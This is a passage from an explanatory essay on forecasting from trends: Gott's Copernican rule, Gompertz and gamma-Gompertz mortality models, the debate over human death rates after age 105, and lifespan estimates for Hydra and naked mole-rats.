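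Even so, the case shows that a long record does not guarantee a good forecast. The data covered two millennia, about 28 times the forecast distance, and the typical error of the fit was only 7%. But measured in doublings, the extrapolation was enormous, because the population had doubled fewer than five times in that period and the formula predicted infinitely many more doublings. The narrow range of ±5.5 years also assumed that the curve was right. In an October 2026 commentary in *Science*, quoted by Slashdot, the economist Javier Birchenall calls the episode a warning about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances".

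### Gott's rule

If the data can't reveal when a trend will end, perhaps its age can. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule of this kind in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that an observer should not expect to occupy a special position. Gott applied it to time. If someone comes across a thing at a random moment in its existence, the fraction f of its total lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. There is thus a 95% chance that f is between 0.025 and 0.975. The remaining lifetime is

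future = past × (1 − f)/f,

and putting in the two limits gives

past/39 < future < 39 × past.

Gott used the rule to estimate that the human species will last between 0.2 and 8 million years in total, which is consistent with a present age of about 200,000 years. *Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (Gott, 2007) applied the rule to human spaceflight, which was then about 45 years old. Under the rule, human spaceflight would last another 14 months to 1,755 years.

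By the same reasoning, the chance that a trend will last at least x more years is past/(past + x). A trend that has held for six years has an even chance of lasting another six and a 23% chance of lasting another twenty. The 95% interval for its remaining duration runs from eight weeks to 234 years. The 23% is probably the more useful number for a forecaster who wants to extend the trend by decades.

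Gott, in *Space Longevity*, reports a test on the 313 world leaders who were in power on 27 May 1993. With one case still undecided, the leaders' remaining time in office had fallen within the rule's 95% range in 94.55% of cases. That is very close to 95%, but the ranges are very wide. For a leader five years into the job, the range runs from seven weeks to 195 years.

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, accepts that there is some truth in the rule but denies that it can predict as universally as Gott claims. One problem is that the 95% holds on average over random moments, before anyone looks at the thing's age. Once the age is known, the probability also depends on how long such things usually last. Gott's numbers follow only if the forecaster knows so little about the timescale that a lifetime of 1 to 10 years seems as likely as one of 10 to 100 or of 1,000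 to 10,000, and forecasters usually know more than that.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. The population trend was about 1,960 years old in 1960. Under Gott's rule, it would have had a 97% chance of lasting until 2026 and a lower limit of 50 more years. It lasted about 33. One miss proves little, since a 95% rule should miss one time in twenty. But 1960 wasn't a random moment in the history of population growth. People were worrying about population because it was growing exceptionally fast, and the growth rate was about to peak. Forecasters tend to notice trends when they are most dramatic, which may well be near the end. The age of a trend also depends on when the forecaster decides it began.

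Gott's rule also implies a hazard rate. If the chance of reaching a total age A is past/A, the hazard rate at that age is 1/A per year, so it falls with age, from about 17% a year for a trend aged six to under 2% for one aged sixty. That may be reasonable for some trends, but it is badly wrong for people. Under the rule, a one-year-old would have an even chance of dying before turning two, while the actual risk in the 2024 US life table is about 0.04%. An 80-year-old would have an even chance of reaching 160.

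## Human death rates by age: does the exponential rise continue?

Gott's rule fails for people because their hazard rate rises with age, and for several decades of adult life it rises very steadily. In its modern form, which Kirkwood gives, Gompertz's law is

μ(x) = α·e^(βx).

Here μ(x) is the hazard rate at age x, α sets its overall level and β is its growth rate. If β is 0.087 per year, the hazard rate doubles every eight years.

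Gompertz also suggested that death has two causes, chance and a growing inability to withstand destruction. Chance can kill at any age. William Makeham later gave it a term of its own:

μ(x) = γ + α·e^(βx).

The constant γ covers accidents, some infections and anything else whose risk doesn't depend on age. It matters most in young adults, where it can badly mislead a forecaster. Suppose γ is 0.0006 per year, and the exponential part is 0.0004 at age 30 and doubles every eight years. The total rises from 0.0010 at 30 to 0.0014 at 38, which looks like a doubling time of more than 16 years. Extending that trend to age 78 gives a hazard rate of about 0.0075. The true value would be 0.0262, because the exponential part has doubled six times by then and the constant adds little.

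Neither formula works for children. Avraam, Arnold and colleagues (2016), in *On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics*, describe a death rate that starts high at birth, reaches its lowest point at around 10, and then has a hump between about 10 and 35, mostly because of accidents. The exponential rise is clear from about 40. Kirkwood cites a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States in three different years. The level of mortality varied greatly, but after 40 the doubling time was consistently around eight years. Australian prisoners of war in Japanese camps in 1945 died at far higher rates than civilians in Australia, yet their death rates rose with age at about the same pace. (The law is still approximate, as the bend in the 2024 US life table shows.)

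The exponential rise is harder to check after about age 80, as the number of survivors shrinks. Gompertz noticed that the annual risk of death in the tables of his time stayed near 25% from age 92 onwards. If that was right, an annuity would be worth the same at every age above 92, and there would be no definite limit to life. In better records, however, the risk keeps rising well past 25%, to nearly 50% at age 105.

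Biologists began to take the question seriously in 1992, when two papers in *Science* reported that death rates levelled off in large populations of fruit flies and medflies. According to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* (Gavrilov and Gavrilova, 2019), such results convinced researchers that the rise in death rates universally slows late in life, and for years hardly anyone in the field doubted it.

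### How a population can level off when nobody does

Death rates can level off at old ages even if no one's ageing slows down. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors are increasingly robust, and the average risk of death rises more slowly with age than any individual's.

Suppose half of a population of 80-year-olds are robust, with a hazard rate of 0.05 per year, and half are frail, with a rate of 0.15. Everyone's rate doubles every eight years. By age 88, 56% of the robust group and 18% of the frail group are still alive. Their rates are now 0.10 and 0.30, but three quarters of the survivors are robust, so the average has risen only from 0.10 to 0.15. At 96 it is 0.21. A demographer who couldn't tell the groups apart would see the average rise at about half the normal pace between 80 and 96. But by 96 the frail group has almost died out, so the average nearly doubles over the next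 eight years, to 0.40.

So two groups give a temporary slowdown. A permanent plateau needs a supply of ever more robust people, however few, so researchers usually assume that frailty follows a gamma distribution, a lopsided distribution over the positive numbers. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* (Böhnstedt, Gampe and Putter, 2021) uses the resulting gamma-Gompertz model, in which each person has a fixed frailty z and a hazard rate of z·a·e^(bx), where x is the number of years since some adult age such as 60. At the starting age, frailty has an average of 1 and a variance of σ².

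For someone of average frailty, the hazard accumulated by age x is

H(x) = (a/b)(e^(bx) − 1).

A person with frailty z survives to x with probability e^(−zH). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives the share of the population still alive:

S(x) = (1 + σ²H)^(−1/σ²).

The population's hazard rate is the rate at which ln S falls, so

h(x) = a·e^(bx) / [1 + σ²(a/b)(e^(bx) − 1)].

The numerator is Gompertz's law, and the denominator grows as frail people die. At very high ages both are proportional to e^(bx), which cancels, and the hazard rate approaches

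b/σ².

Differentiating ln h gives the hazard rate's relative growth rate, b − σ²h. Ageing raises the hazard rate at the rate b, while the deaths of frail people slow its growth by σ²h, which increases with h. The hazard rate therefore follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of b/σ². If everyone is equally frail, σ² is zero and Gompertz's law holds at every age.

Böhnstedt and colleagues fitted the model to French-Canadian women and estimated a = 0.015 at age 60, b = 0.085 and σ² = 0.043. These values put the ceiling at about 2 per year, a rate at which 86% of people would die within a year. The population's death rate is 0.18 at age 90, only 9% of the ceiling, and 0.51 at 105, where it is still rising. Frailty differences of this size slow the rise, but the death rate would level off only at ages nobody reaches.

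Experiments on frailty have had mixed results. In one that Kirkwood describes, researchers used genetically identical fruit flies and removed as many early environmental differences as they could. Death rates still slowed late in life in 101 of 106 populations, including the controls, so differences from early development were probably not the main cause. But in nematode worms, individual stress responses predicted lifespan even among genetically identical animals, which is consistent with the frailty explanation.

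Demographers also build logistic curves into life tables. Avraam and colleagues note that a common procedure for smoothing noisy death rates above age 80 uses a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. This procedure makes the rise in death rates slow at the highest ages, so the resulting table can't help settle whether the real rise slows, which requires individual records.

### The Italians

*The Plateau of Human Mortality* (Barbi, Lagona and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known test. It used records of everyone in Italy who was 105 or older at some point between the start of 2009 and the end of 2015. There were 3,836 such people, 463 of them men. Italy's statistical institute required each municipality that had reported such a resident to provide a death certificate for everyone who had died and a certificate of survival for everyone who should still have been alive. It also collected birth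 certificates for those over 110.

The researchers compared a constant hazard rate after age 105 with one that changes exponentially, and adjusted both for sex and year of birth. They counted the 953 people still alive at the end of the study as having survived at least that long. People already past 105 in 2009 were counted only from then on, since anyone who had died earlier could not have been in the sample.

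For women born in 1904, the estimated constant death rate was 0.645 per year. That means a 47.5% chance of dying within a year and an average of 1.55 more years of life, whether a woman is 105 or 109. When the rate was allowed to vary with age, its estimated slope was 0.013 per year, with a standard error of 0.017. The same generation of women had a slope of 0.103 between ages 65 and 80. Extending that 15-year trend another 25 years gives a death rate of 0.92 at age 105, more than 40% above the estimated constant rate. At 110, the trend gives a rate of about 1.5.

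The standard error gives a 95% interval for the slope of roughly −0.02 to 0.046. A death rate that doubles every eight years would need a slope of 0.087, far outside this interval, but one that doubles every 15 years is just inside it. So the Italian data are strong evidence that the usual exponential rise does not continue after 105, but much weaker evidence that death rates stop rising. The data are also mostly about ages 105 to 108, where 90% of the observation time falls.

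Barbi and colleagues say the loss of frail people is an important cause of the slowdown. But it is hard to produce a line this flat with the simple gamma-Gompertz model. If the model starts from the slope measured at ages 65 to 80 and reaches a hazard rate of 0.645 at age 105, it needs a σ² of about 0.05, and its hazard rate at 105 is still growing by 7% a year, more than three standard errors above the Italian estimate. Something else may contribute. Barbi and colleagues suggest better care for the very old and evolutionary explanations, and errors in the data are another possibility.

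### False ages

If a clerk records a 90-year-old as 100, the data include a supposed 100-year-old with a 90-year-old's risk of death. People who are really 100 die at a higher rate, so those with exaggerated ages make up a growing share of the survivors. Understated ages don't cancel this out, because people who are older than their records show die sooner and drop out of the data. In *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus*, Newman (2018) simulated an error rate of 1 in 1,000 at age 50. By age 100, people with exaggerated ages made up over 13% of the group.

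Newman also found that late-life slowing is weaker in countries with more complete birth and death registration. A statistical model with four variables (birth registration, death registration, infant mortality and continent) accounted for more than half of the variation in slowing between populations. This suggests that poor records contribute to the slowing, but continents and infant death rates differ for many reasons besides record-keeping. Newman measured slowing by comparing ages 90–95 with ages 50–55, so the result isn't direct evidence about people over 105.

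In *Plane inclinations* (2018), Newman added random errors of five and ten years to an exponential curve and produced a plateau much like the one in the Italian study, with errors in fewer than 1 in 500 records. Newman also fitted the exponential line to 861 different age ranges and found that the range Barbi and colleagues had chosen, 65 to 80, gave the largest gap between the line and the death rates at high ages. This is a fair criticism of how dramatic the gap looks, but it doesn't affect the estimated slope after 105, which comes only from people over that age.

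Official documents are a weaker safeguard against age errors than they seem. Newman describes the case of Carrie White, whom record-keepers accepted as the world's oldest person. Her documents withstood 24 years of scrutiny. In 2012 it emerged that a clerical error by a worker in a mental institution had raised her age from 102 to 116, and that every later document had copied the error.

Wachter (2018), in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus*, replied for the Italian team by calculating how many false ages Newman's scenario requires. Under the fitted exponential curve, only 64 in a million 100-year-olds live to 110. If 1 in 200 people had a wrong age, and a quarter of those errors added ten years, there would be 1,250 false 110-year-olds for every 64 real ones, so about 95% of people recorded as 110 would really be 100. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the share would still be about 80%. Wachter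 finds this wildly implausible for Italy, where each municipality recorded births chronologically in a separate bound volume for each year, so a clerk could hardly have entered a birth in a volume from ten years earlier.

This is a good answer for the people whose birth certificates the institute collected, but only 88 of the 3,836 lived past 110. Gavrilov and Gavrilova regard the quality of the data at 105 to 109 as uncertain. They also point to a dip in the death rate at exactly 100 in the curve for Italian women born in 1904, which probably comes from people in their nineties rounding up. (That part of the curve uses general population statistics and not the specially checked records.)

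For their own evidence, they searched early US censuses, birth certificates and military records for people born in 1900 whom the Social Security Administration's death file listed as dying at 106 or older. They checked 930 records. The share of ages they couldn't confirm rose from 12% at age 100 to 17% at 105 and 35% at 109 and above. The death rate levelled off when they included all the records, but kept rising when they used only the confirmed ones.

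The share of unconfirmed records grows with age, as the error theory predicts, and removing those records changed the shape of the curve, so any plateau in unchecked data is unconvincing. But an unconfirmed age isn't necessarily false, and American records from 1900 were much patchier than Italian ones. I think errors could explain the Italian plateau only if they were far more common than anyone has shown.

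### Flat, or rising slowly?

Later studies with more people have narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *Human mortality at extreme age* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the Italian records together with French records of 9,808 people, using a family of curves that includes a constant hazard rate as a special case. A constant rate fitted poorly from age 105. If the rate were constant from that age, data would deviate from it at least this much about 4% of the time in Italy and less than once in a million times in France. From age 108, a constant rate of about 0.7 per year, or roughly a 49% chance of surviving each further year, fitted both countries well.

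But only 415 of the Italians and about 1,200 of the French lived past 108, and almost any reasonable curve will fit a small enough group. Using simulated data, Belzile and colleagues found that these records, combined with an international database, would very probably have revealed a steep rise towards a fixed limit on lifespan below 130 years. The data could not rule out a gentle rise, because a Gompertz curve with a very small slope fitted as well as a constant rate.

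In *The question of the human mortality plateau*, Dang, Meslé and colleagues (2023) applied an improved version of the Italian study's method to 3,789 deceased French people born between 1883 and 1901. The slope was above zero in every version of the model, and they found no evidence of a plateau. In *Mortality above Age 105. New Data, New Models*, Camarda, Meslé and colleagues (2025) reached the same preliminary conclusion with updated French data.

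The newer data make recent generations look shorter-lived than they are unless the analysis corrects for missing survivors, as Camarda, Meslé and colleagues (2024) explained in an earlier presentation of that work. The French file contains 14,467 deaths up to 2023, and people enter it only when they die. It includes women born in 1915 who died at 106, but not women of that generation who were still alive at the end of 2023.

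In *Regularities in human mortality after age 105*, Alvarez, Villavicencio and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 13,000 checked records from eight populations without assuming a particular curve. For French women, the hazard rate was 0.64 at 105 and rose slowly to about 0.8 at 110. They concluded that the risk levels off. Camarda co-wrote both this paper and the one by Dang and colleagues, which found no plateau in France.

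The two conclusions could both be right. A rise from 0.64 to 0.8 in five years means the rate doubles in about 15 years, roughly twice the usual time. Doubling every eight years would have brought it to 0.99 by age 110. Alvarez and colleagues call the slower rise "levelling-off" because many theories predict a curve that approaches a ceiling without ever becoming flat, whereas Dang and colleagues tested whether the slope is zero. After age 113 the data are too sparse to provide much evidence either way, since only 18 of the 8,990 French women in the database lived that long.

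Gavrilov and Gavrilova make a related criticism of the Italian result, using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The constant rate beats the exponential curve by only about 1.4 points, and they would want at least 10 for strong support. No data could meet that standard, because the exponential curve includes the constant rate as a special case and so always fits at least as well. The most the constant rate can gain is the 2-point penalty for the extra parameter. The wide interval for the slope is better evidence that support for the constant rate is weak.

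### How many people it takes

Böhnstedt and colleagues calculated how much data a study needs to detect a real slowdown. They had records of 20,917 women and 10,878 men who were born in Quebec between 1880 and 1896 and died there at 90 or older, with ages checked against parish registers. The women's death rates appeared to bend below the Gompertz line, but the standard test couldn't rule out the line for either sex (p = 0.12 for women and 0.28 for men).

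That result means very little, because even if the slowdown was as large as the model estimated, the test had only a 29% chance of detecting it in the women and a 14% chance in the men. By the same method, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 110,000 people who had survived to 90, or around 420,000 if σ² were half as large.

Adding younger people would make the slowdown much easier to detect. Including everyone who survived to 85 would raise the chance of detecting it among the women from 29% to 61%, and starting at 80 would raise it to 90%. Deaths among people in their early eighties show little of the slowdown, but they help to estimate the exponential curve more precisely, and the test measures the slowdown as a departure from that curve. However, the result would depend more on the model, which has to be right over the whole age range.

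The starting assumption matters a great deal when data are this thin. Barbi and colleagues tested whether their Italian data contradicted a constant hazard rate, while Böhnstedt and colleagues tested whether their French-Canadian data contradicted Gompertz's law. Neither dataset contradicted its starting assumption, so a reader who took both tests at face value would believe that death rates plateau among Italians but rise exponentially without end among French-Canadians.

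### The odds of reaching 122

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.5 per year at age 105. If it stays there, the chance of living another 17 years, to 122, is

e^(−0.5 × 17) = e^(−8.5), or about 1 in 5,000.

If it doubles every eight years instead, the hazard accumulated over those 17 years is

0.5 × (8/ln 2) × (2^(17/8) − 1) = 19.4,

and the chance is e^(−19.4), about 4 in a billion. The two curves start at the same point and differ by a factor of more than 50,000 after 17 years. The table adds the slower rise that the French data suggest, and a second column that starts from the Italian estimate.

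| Hazard rate after 105 | Chance of reaching 122, starting at 0.5 | Chance of reaching 122, starting at 0.645 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 58,000 |
| Doubles every 15 years | 1 in 410,000 | 1 in 17 million |
| Doubles every 8 years | 1 in 270 million | 1 in 74 billion |

The Italian data can't clearly separate the first two rows, which differ by a factor of about 300 in the last column.

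Predictions of the maximum human lifespan depend almost entirely on whether the death rate stays constant after age 105 or keeps rising, but for other purposes the difference hardly matters. At a starting rate of 0.645 per year, people aged 105 live another 1.55 years on average if the rate is constant and about 1.38 if it doubles every eight years. If 200 of a life table's 100,000 newborns reach 105, this changes life expectancy at birth by about three hours. An insurer can ignore it when pricing most pensions.

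Jeanne Calment of France, the only person on record as having reached 122, died in 1997 at the age of 122 years and 164 days, more than three years older than anyone else. *Response to Comment on "The plateau of human mortality"*, by the Italian study's team, argues that her record is plausible if the plateau they found is real. The table broadly supports this. If 20,000 people reached 105 and faced the Italian death rate at that age, the chance that at least one would reach 122 is about 29% if the rate then stays constant, 1 in 860 if it doubles every 15 years, and 1 in 3.7 million if it doubles every eight.

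Jeanne Calment's case is such strong evidence only if it is genuine. *Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997* disputes her record, and Gavrilov and Gavrilova take seriously the theory that her daughter assumed her identity in 1934. Censuses and official papers would not have exposed the switch, because the documents would have been authentic. Most scientists accept the record, and DNA testing could settle the question.

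## Laboratory animals: lifespans of centuries inferred from a few years

Researchers who breed their own animals can record every birth, so they needn't worry about misrecorded ages. Flies and worms also die soon enough for one team to follow a whole population until the last death. Long-lived animals rarely die during a study, so researchers have to calculate their lifespans from a handful of deaths over a few years, and the results can run to centuries.

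Hydra is a freshwater polyp up to about a centimetre long that usually reproduces by growing buds that become new animals. In *Diversity of ageing across the tree of life* (2014), Jones, Scheuerlein and colleagues compared 46 species and ended each one's mortality curve at the age when 5% of adults were still alive. That age was 25 days for nematode worms, 102 years for Japanese women and 1,400 years for *Hydra magnipapillata*.

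The demographer Ralf Schaible supplied the unpublished data behind the estimate. If the data came from the experiment that his institute began in March 2006, the observation window was less than eight years, and the forecast distance was more than 170 times as long.

The death rate looked constant at all adult ages. At a constant hazard rate h, the share still alive after t years is e^(−ht), so the forecast implies

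e^(−1400h) = 0.05, and h = ln 20 / 1400 = 0.0021 per year.

That is one death a year among about 470 polyps.

*Constant mortality and fertility over age in Hydra* (Schaible, Scheuerlein and colleagues, 2015) covers 2,256 animals from two species, in 12 cohorts at two laboratories. The observations total 3.9 million days, or about 10,700 animal-years (one animal-year is one animal watched for one year). Death rates were again very low and constant, and fertility didn't systematically decline with age, but the death rate was higher than before. *Forever young* (2015), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, puts it at 0.6% a year, which would leave 5% of the animals alive after 500 years. Archer and Hosken's commentary on the study, *Evolution*, reports this rate, one death per 167 animals a year, for ten of the 12 cohorts. The other two had even fewer deaths,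 and the press release gives 3,000 years for them instead of 500.

| Source of the rate | Hazard rate per year | Age at which 5% remain | Share alive after 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 estimate | 0.0021 | 1,400 years | 5% |
| 2015, ten cohorts | 0.006 | 500 years | 0.02% |
| 2015, two cohorts | 0.001 | 3,000 years | 25% |

The forecast fell by 900 years in about two years, although both studies found that polyps rarely die. When the death rate is this low, a few deaths can change the forecast greatly. In 1,000 animal-years, the expected number of deaths is two at the 2014 rate and six at the main 2015 rate. Even if the higher rate is correct, a sample of that size will contain two deaths or fewer about 6% of the time. The older forecast persists in *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research*, a 2021 review by Holtze, Gorshkova and colleagues, which states that more than 5% of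 Hydra live past 1,000 years.

All these figures leave out accidents, which caused most of the deaths. Some polyps stuck to the lids of their dishes and dried out, and others fell on the floor. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research counted only about five natural deaths a year. If more than half of all deaths were accidental, the total death rate was more than twice the natural one, and survival would fall to 5% in less than 250 years. Leaving out accidents is reasonable for a study of ageing, but it overstates how long the polyps in that basement would live.

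### What a lack of deaths can establish

Suppose that researchers watch some animals for a total of N animal-years and none die. If the true hazard rate is h, the chance of this is e^(−hN). The 95% upper bound is the value of h that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−hN) = 0.05, so h = ln 20 / N, or about 3/N.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no deaths in 1,000 animal-years, the hazard rate is probably below 0.003 per year.

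In a real case, Levitis and Martínez (2013, *The two halves of U-shaped mortality*) checked 122 young Hydra that had grown as buds, and none died before maturity. (Of 344 that developed from eggs, 159 died.) The rule also works per animal, so a bud's chance of dying before maturity is probably below 3/122, or 2.5%. But Hydra can mature in as little as five to ten days. If each bud took ten days, the 122 animals add up to only 3.3 animal-years of observation, and the upper bound on the yearly hazard rate is 0.9. The absence of deaths would then be compatible with more than half of the animals dying within a year.

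The same calculation produces lifespans of centuries. At a constant hazard rate h, 5% of animals survive to age ln 20 / h. If the rate is at its upper bound of ln 20 / N, that age is N years. So if 1,000 polyps all survive for one year, even the pessimistic forecast is that 5% of them will live for at least 1,000 years. A hundred polyps that all survive for ten years give the same result. The formula treats animals and years as interchangeable, which is valid only if the hazard rate never changes with age. Adding more animals makes the estimate more precise for the ages they have reached but provides no information about later ages.

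The same extrapolation can fail badly for people. The press release compares Hydra's 0.6% annual risk of death with the risk for people in their twenties, but in the 2024 US life table it is closer to the risk for someone in their fifties. If that risk stayed constant, 5% of those people would also live another 500 years. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (2026) does a similar calculation with Swiss death rates and gets enormous lifespans, but it deliberately uses the constant rate as a baseline for a population that doesn't age.

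The ages of the individual animals in the Hydra study aren't enough to reliably distinguish ageing at the human pace from no ageing at all. Five natural deaths a year for nearly ten years makes about 45 deaths, which is enough to estimate a constant death rate to within about a third either way, but gives a much less precise estimate of a trend. If the deaths were spread evenly over eight years of age, the standard error of the hazard rate's yearly growth would be about 0.065. A rate that doubles every eight years, as in Gompertz's law for humans, grows by 0.087 a year, which is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

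The study has better evidence than this because its cohorts came from lineages of different ages. Schaible and colleagues give cohort ages of up to 41 years, and Archer and Hosken explain that the German team began with lineages already more than 33 years old. A death rate that doubles every eight years would rise about 35-fold over 41 years, and no rise of that size occurred. But this evidence counts only if a bud inherits its lineage's age. The comparison between old and young lineages is also imperfect, since the one lineage known to be young belonged to a different species and lived in California.

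Hydra doesn't age on the schedule that standard evolutionary theories predict. Under two of those theories, ageing begins soon after sexual maturity, and eight years is about 300 times the age at which Hydra can mature. Archer and Hosken think this conclusion holds even if Hydra starts ageing later. They also note that an earlier study found constant death rates over four years, which left open whether four years was long enough, and they ask the same question about eight years.

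The forecast would fail if mortality started rising late. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.006 for ten years and then doubled every eight, the first ten years would look the same as under a constant rate, but 5% of the polyps would survive to about 54 years, not 500.

The argument for centuries of life therefore depends more on biology than on the number of deaths. Hydra replaces all its cells within about four weeks, according to the press release, and pushes old ones out of its body, so damage has little chance to build up. This is a good reason to expect the death rate to stay low for longer than anyone has watched, but it doesn't establish how much longer, and it might not hold under other conditions.

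### Ageing in the cold

In a related species, *Hydra oligactis*, ageing can depend on temperature. *The Bioelectrics of Immortality and Mortality in Cold-Sensitive Hydra oligactis* (Kapsetaki, Pimkina and colleagues, 2025) describes a strain that doesn't appear to age at 22°C. At 10°C it starts to reproduce sexually and grows ovaries and testes within three to four weeks. Signs of ageing appear within 30 days. The animals become worse at catching prey and moving food into the gut, lose stem cells, and die by day 150.

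Someone who observed this strain only at 22°C could have projected a lifespan of centuries, and a drop of 12 degrees would have reduced it to five months. Levitis and Martínez link the decline to sexual reproduction, so the cold may not be the direct cause. The 500-year figure concerns other species kept at a steady 18°C, so this decline doesn't refute it. But that figure assumes that laboratory conditions will stay the same for five centuries, including the temperature, the food given three times a week and the protection from predators.

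### Naked mole-rats

The naked mole-rat is a mouse-sized rodent. An animal of its size should live for six years at most, but some naked mole-rats have lived past 30. *Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws by not increasing with age* (Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein, 2018) analysed 3,299 animals from one collection, starting at six months old, when they mature. Only 447 had died. The risk of death was about 8 in 100,000 per day, or 2.9% a year, and did not rise with age. The researchers called the species "a non-aging mammal".

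The other 2,852 animals were censored, meaning they left the study before anyone saw them die a natural death. Some went to other collections, researchers killed some healthy ones for experiments, and the rest were still alive when the team compiled its records. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard technique, counts each animal for as long as it was observed. If 200 animals reach a certain age, 50 then leave, and one of the remaining 150 dies, the method multiplies the estimated survival by 149/150. This works if the animals that leave would have had the same prospects as those that stay.

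By this method, an estimated 61.6% of mature mole-rats survived to 30. But the last death in the main dataset occurred just before age 18, when 23 animals remained. These animals left the study alive, one by one, over roughly the next twelve years. With no more deaths, the curve stayed flat, so the estimate for age 30 is just the estimate for age 18 carried forward.

Dammann, Scherag and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on 'Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws'*, found that the raw data contained no deaths from July 1978 to the end of January 2008, about three quarters of the time the records covered. Ruby's team confirmed that the dataset included only animals that were alive after January 2008.

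This makes old animals' risk of death look lower than it is. Imagine that 100 mole-rats were born in 1990 and 60 died before 2008. Only the 40 survivors are in the data, where they contribute 720 animal-years and no deaths for the period before 2008. Dammann and colleagues showed the effect in 339 mole-rats of a related group, *Fukomys*. When they deleted every animal that had died before 2010, median survival rose from 8.0 to 10.8 years and the estimated hazard rate fell by more than a quarter.

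They also objected that the dataset was much less informative about old age than its size suggested. The colony had expanded rapidly after 2007, so 87% of the animals had been observed for eight years or less. In a typical mammal with the naked mole-rat's maximum lifespan, the rise in death rates might not become visible until about age 17.

Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein (2019), in *Response to comment on 'Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws'*, handled the missing deaths in the standard way, by counting each animal only from January 2008. The Italian study treated people who were already past 105 when it began in the same way. An analysis that begins in 2008 doesn't require knowing which animals died before then, so Dammann and colleagues were wrong to doubt that any such method could work without the number of missing animals.

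Estimated survival at the end of the curve fell from 61.6% to 51.9%. This means the hazard accumulated over the whole age range was 35% higher than Ruby's team had first calculated, though they described the effect as minimal. Dammann and colleagues were right that the original figures were too optimistic. The main finding still held, because the hazard rate showed no increase with age.

### Five more years of mole-rats

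*Five years later, with double the demographic data, naked mole-rat mortality rates* (Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein, 2024) extended the records to March 2021, for a total of 6,893 animals and 755 deaths. A separate analysis used only observations made after the first study's data collection ended in May 2016. At every age, the new hazard rates were either lower than the old ones or statistically indistinguishable from them.

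This makes it very unlikely that the missing records explain the flat hazard rate. The new data were also a proper test of the claim, which was made before the observations. However, they came from the same collection as the earlier data, and no other is large enough to repeat the study.

The researchers also compared naked mole-rats with 966 *Fukomys* mole-rats, whose hazard rate rose with age, although more gradually than in most mammals. The method can therefore detect ageing in similar animals, even with less than half as many deaths as in the naked mole-rat data. This makes it harder to dismiss the naked mole-rat result as an effect of captivity or a statistical artefact.

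The five years did little to extend the age range of the claim, which is still statistically robust only up to about age 18, as in 2018. The last recorded death was at 30.9 years, when just ten animals were left. A single death-rate estimate covers all ages above 18, so low rates at 20 could hide higher ones at 30. Estimated survival was 55.5% at age 35, where the curve ends, so the data still hadn't reached the median lifespan.

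Reviewers objected that nobody can rule out ageing with half the survival curve missing. Ruby's team replied that in mice, horses and humans, death rates clearly rise well before half the population has died. They also noted that worse care would have killed more animals and so revealed more of the curve, without providing any more evidence about ageing. The second point is correct, because the ages that researchers have observed matter more than the share of animals that have died. The first is weaker, because it assumes that a mole-rat's life follows the same pattern as a mouse's, only stretched out, which is the point in dispute.

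A changing mix of animals could also conceal some ageing. Breeders die at about a fifth the rate of non-breeders, and they make up a growing share of the population at older ages, partly because researchers are more likely to kill non-breeders for experiments. If breeders were 5% of the young animals and half of the old ones, every animal's risk could rise by 60% with age while the average stayed the same. Ruby and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and found no rise in either, although splitting the data leaves fewer deaths at each age.

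They had conceded in 2018 that no amount of data could rule out ageing that starts later, since each extra year without a rise only pushes back the earliest possible start. A rise at age 25 or 30 would still be easy to recognize if enough animals lived that long under observation. The colony's growth peaked in 2010, and about 350 of the animals born that year were still there in 2016. The survivors will turn 20 in 2030.

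## Life expectancy over calendar time: broken ceilings and slowing gains

Death rates also change from one calendar year to the next, and records of these changes cover much longer periods than any animal study. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) tracks the highest female life expectancy of any country in each year from 1840. This record rose from a little more than 45 years, among Swedish women in 1840, to almost 85, among Japanese women around 2000. A straight line rising by 0.243 years per calendar year accounts for 99.2% of the variation. The male record rose by 0.222 years per year.

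Experts repeatedly announced ceilings on life expectancy during this time. In 1928, when US life expectancy was about 57, the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest possible death rate for each age group and calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. He had no data for New Zealand, where non-Maori women's life expectancy was already 65.93 years in 1921. In 1990 Jay Olshansky and two colleagues put the limit for life expectancy at age 50 at 35 more years, unless a breakthrough slowed ageing itself. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. The ceilings published from 1928 to 1990 were broken, on average, five years after publication.

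Oeppen and Vaupel concluded that forecasters should extend the line, which would bring record life expectancy to 100 in about six decades. If American women stayed between one and ten years behind the record, their life expectancy in 2070 would be between 92.5 and 101.5, compared with the US Social Security Administration's forecast of 83.9.

The broken ceilings are good evidence that experts set limits too low, but not that the line will continue. The line also combines different kinds of progress. Before 1950, most of the gain came from lower death rates among the young, and later it came increasingly from lower death rates among people over 65. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply to Oeppen and Vaupel, argues that the pace has varied as the causes of improvement have changed, and that progress against cardiovascular disease raised life expectancy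 more slowly than earlier progress against infections.

A rough calculation shows why the mix of ages matters. Suppose that nearly all deaths follow Gompertz's law, with death rates rising by β = 0.087 per year of age. If the rate at every age falls by a proportion ρ each calendar year, the whole curve moves to higher ages by ρ/β years, and life expectancy rises by about the same amount. Keeping up with the record line therefore requires

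ρ = 0.243 × 0.087 = 0.021,

a fall of 2.1% a year at every adult age. The 1.1% that the ONS assumes in the long run would give about half the historical pace.

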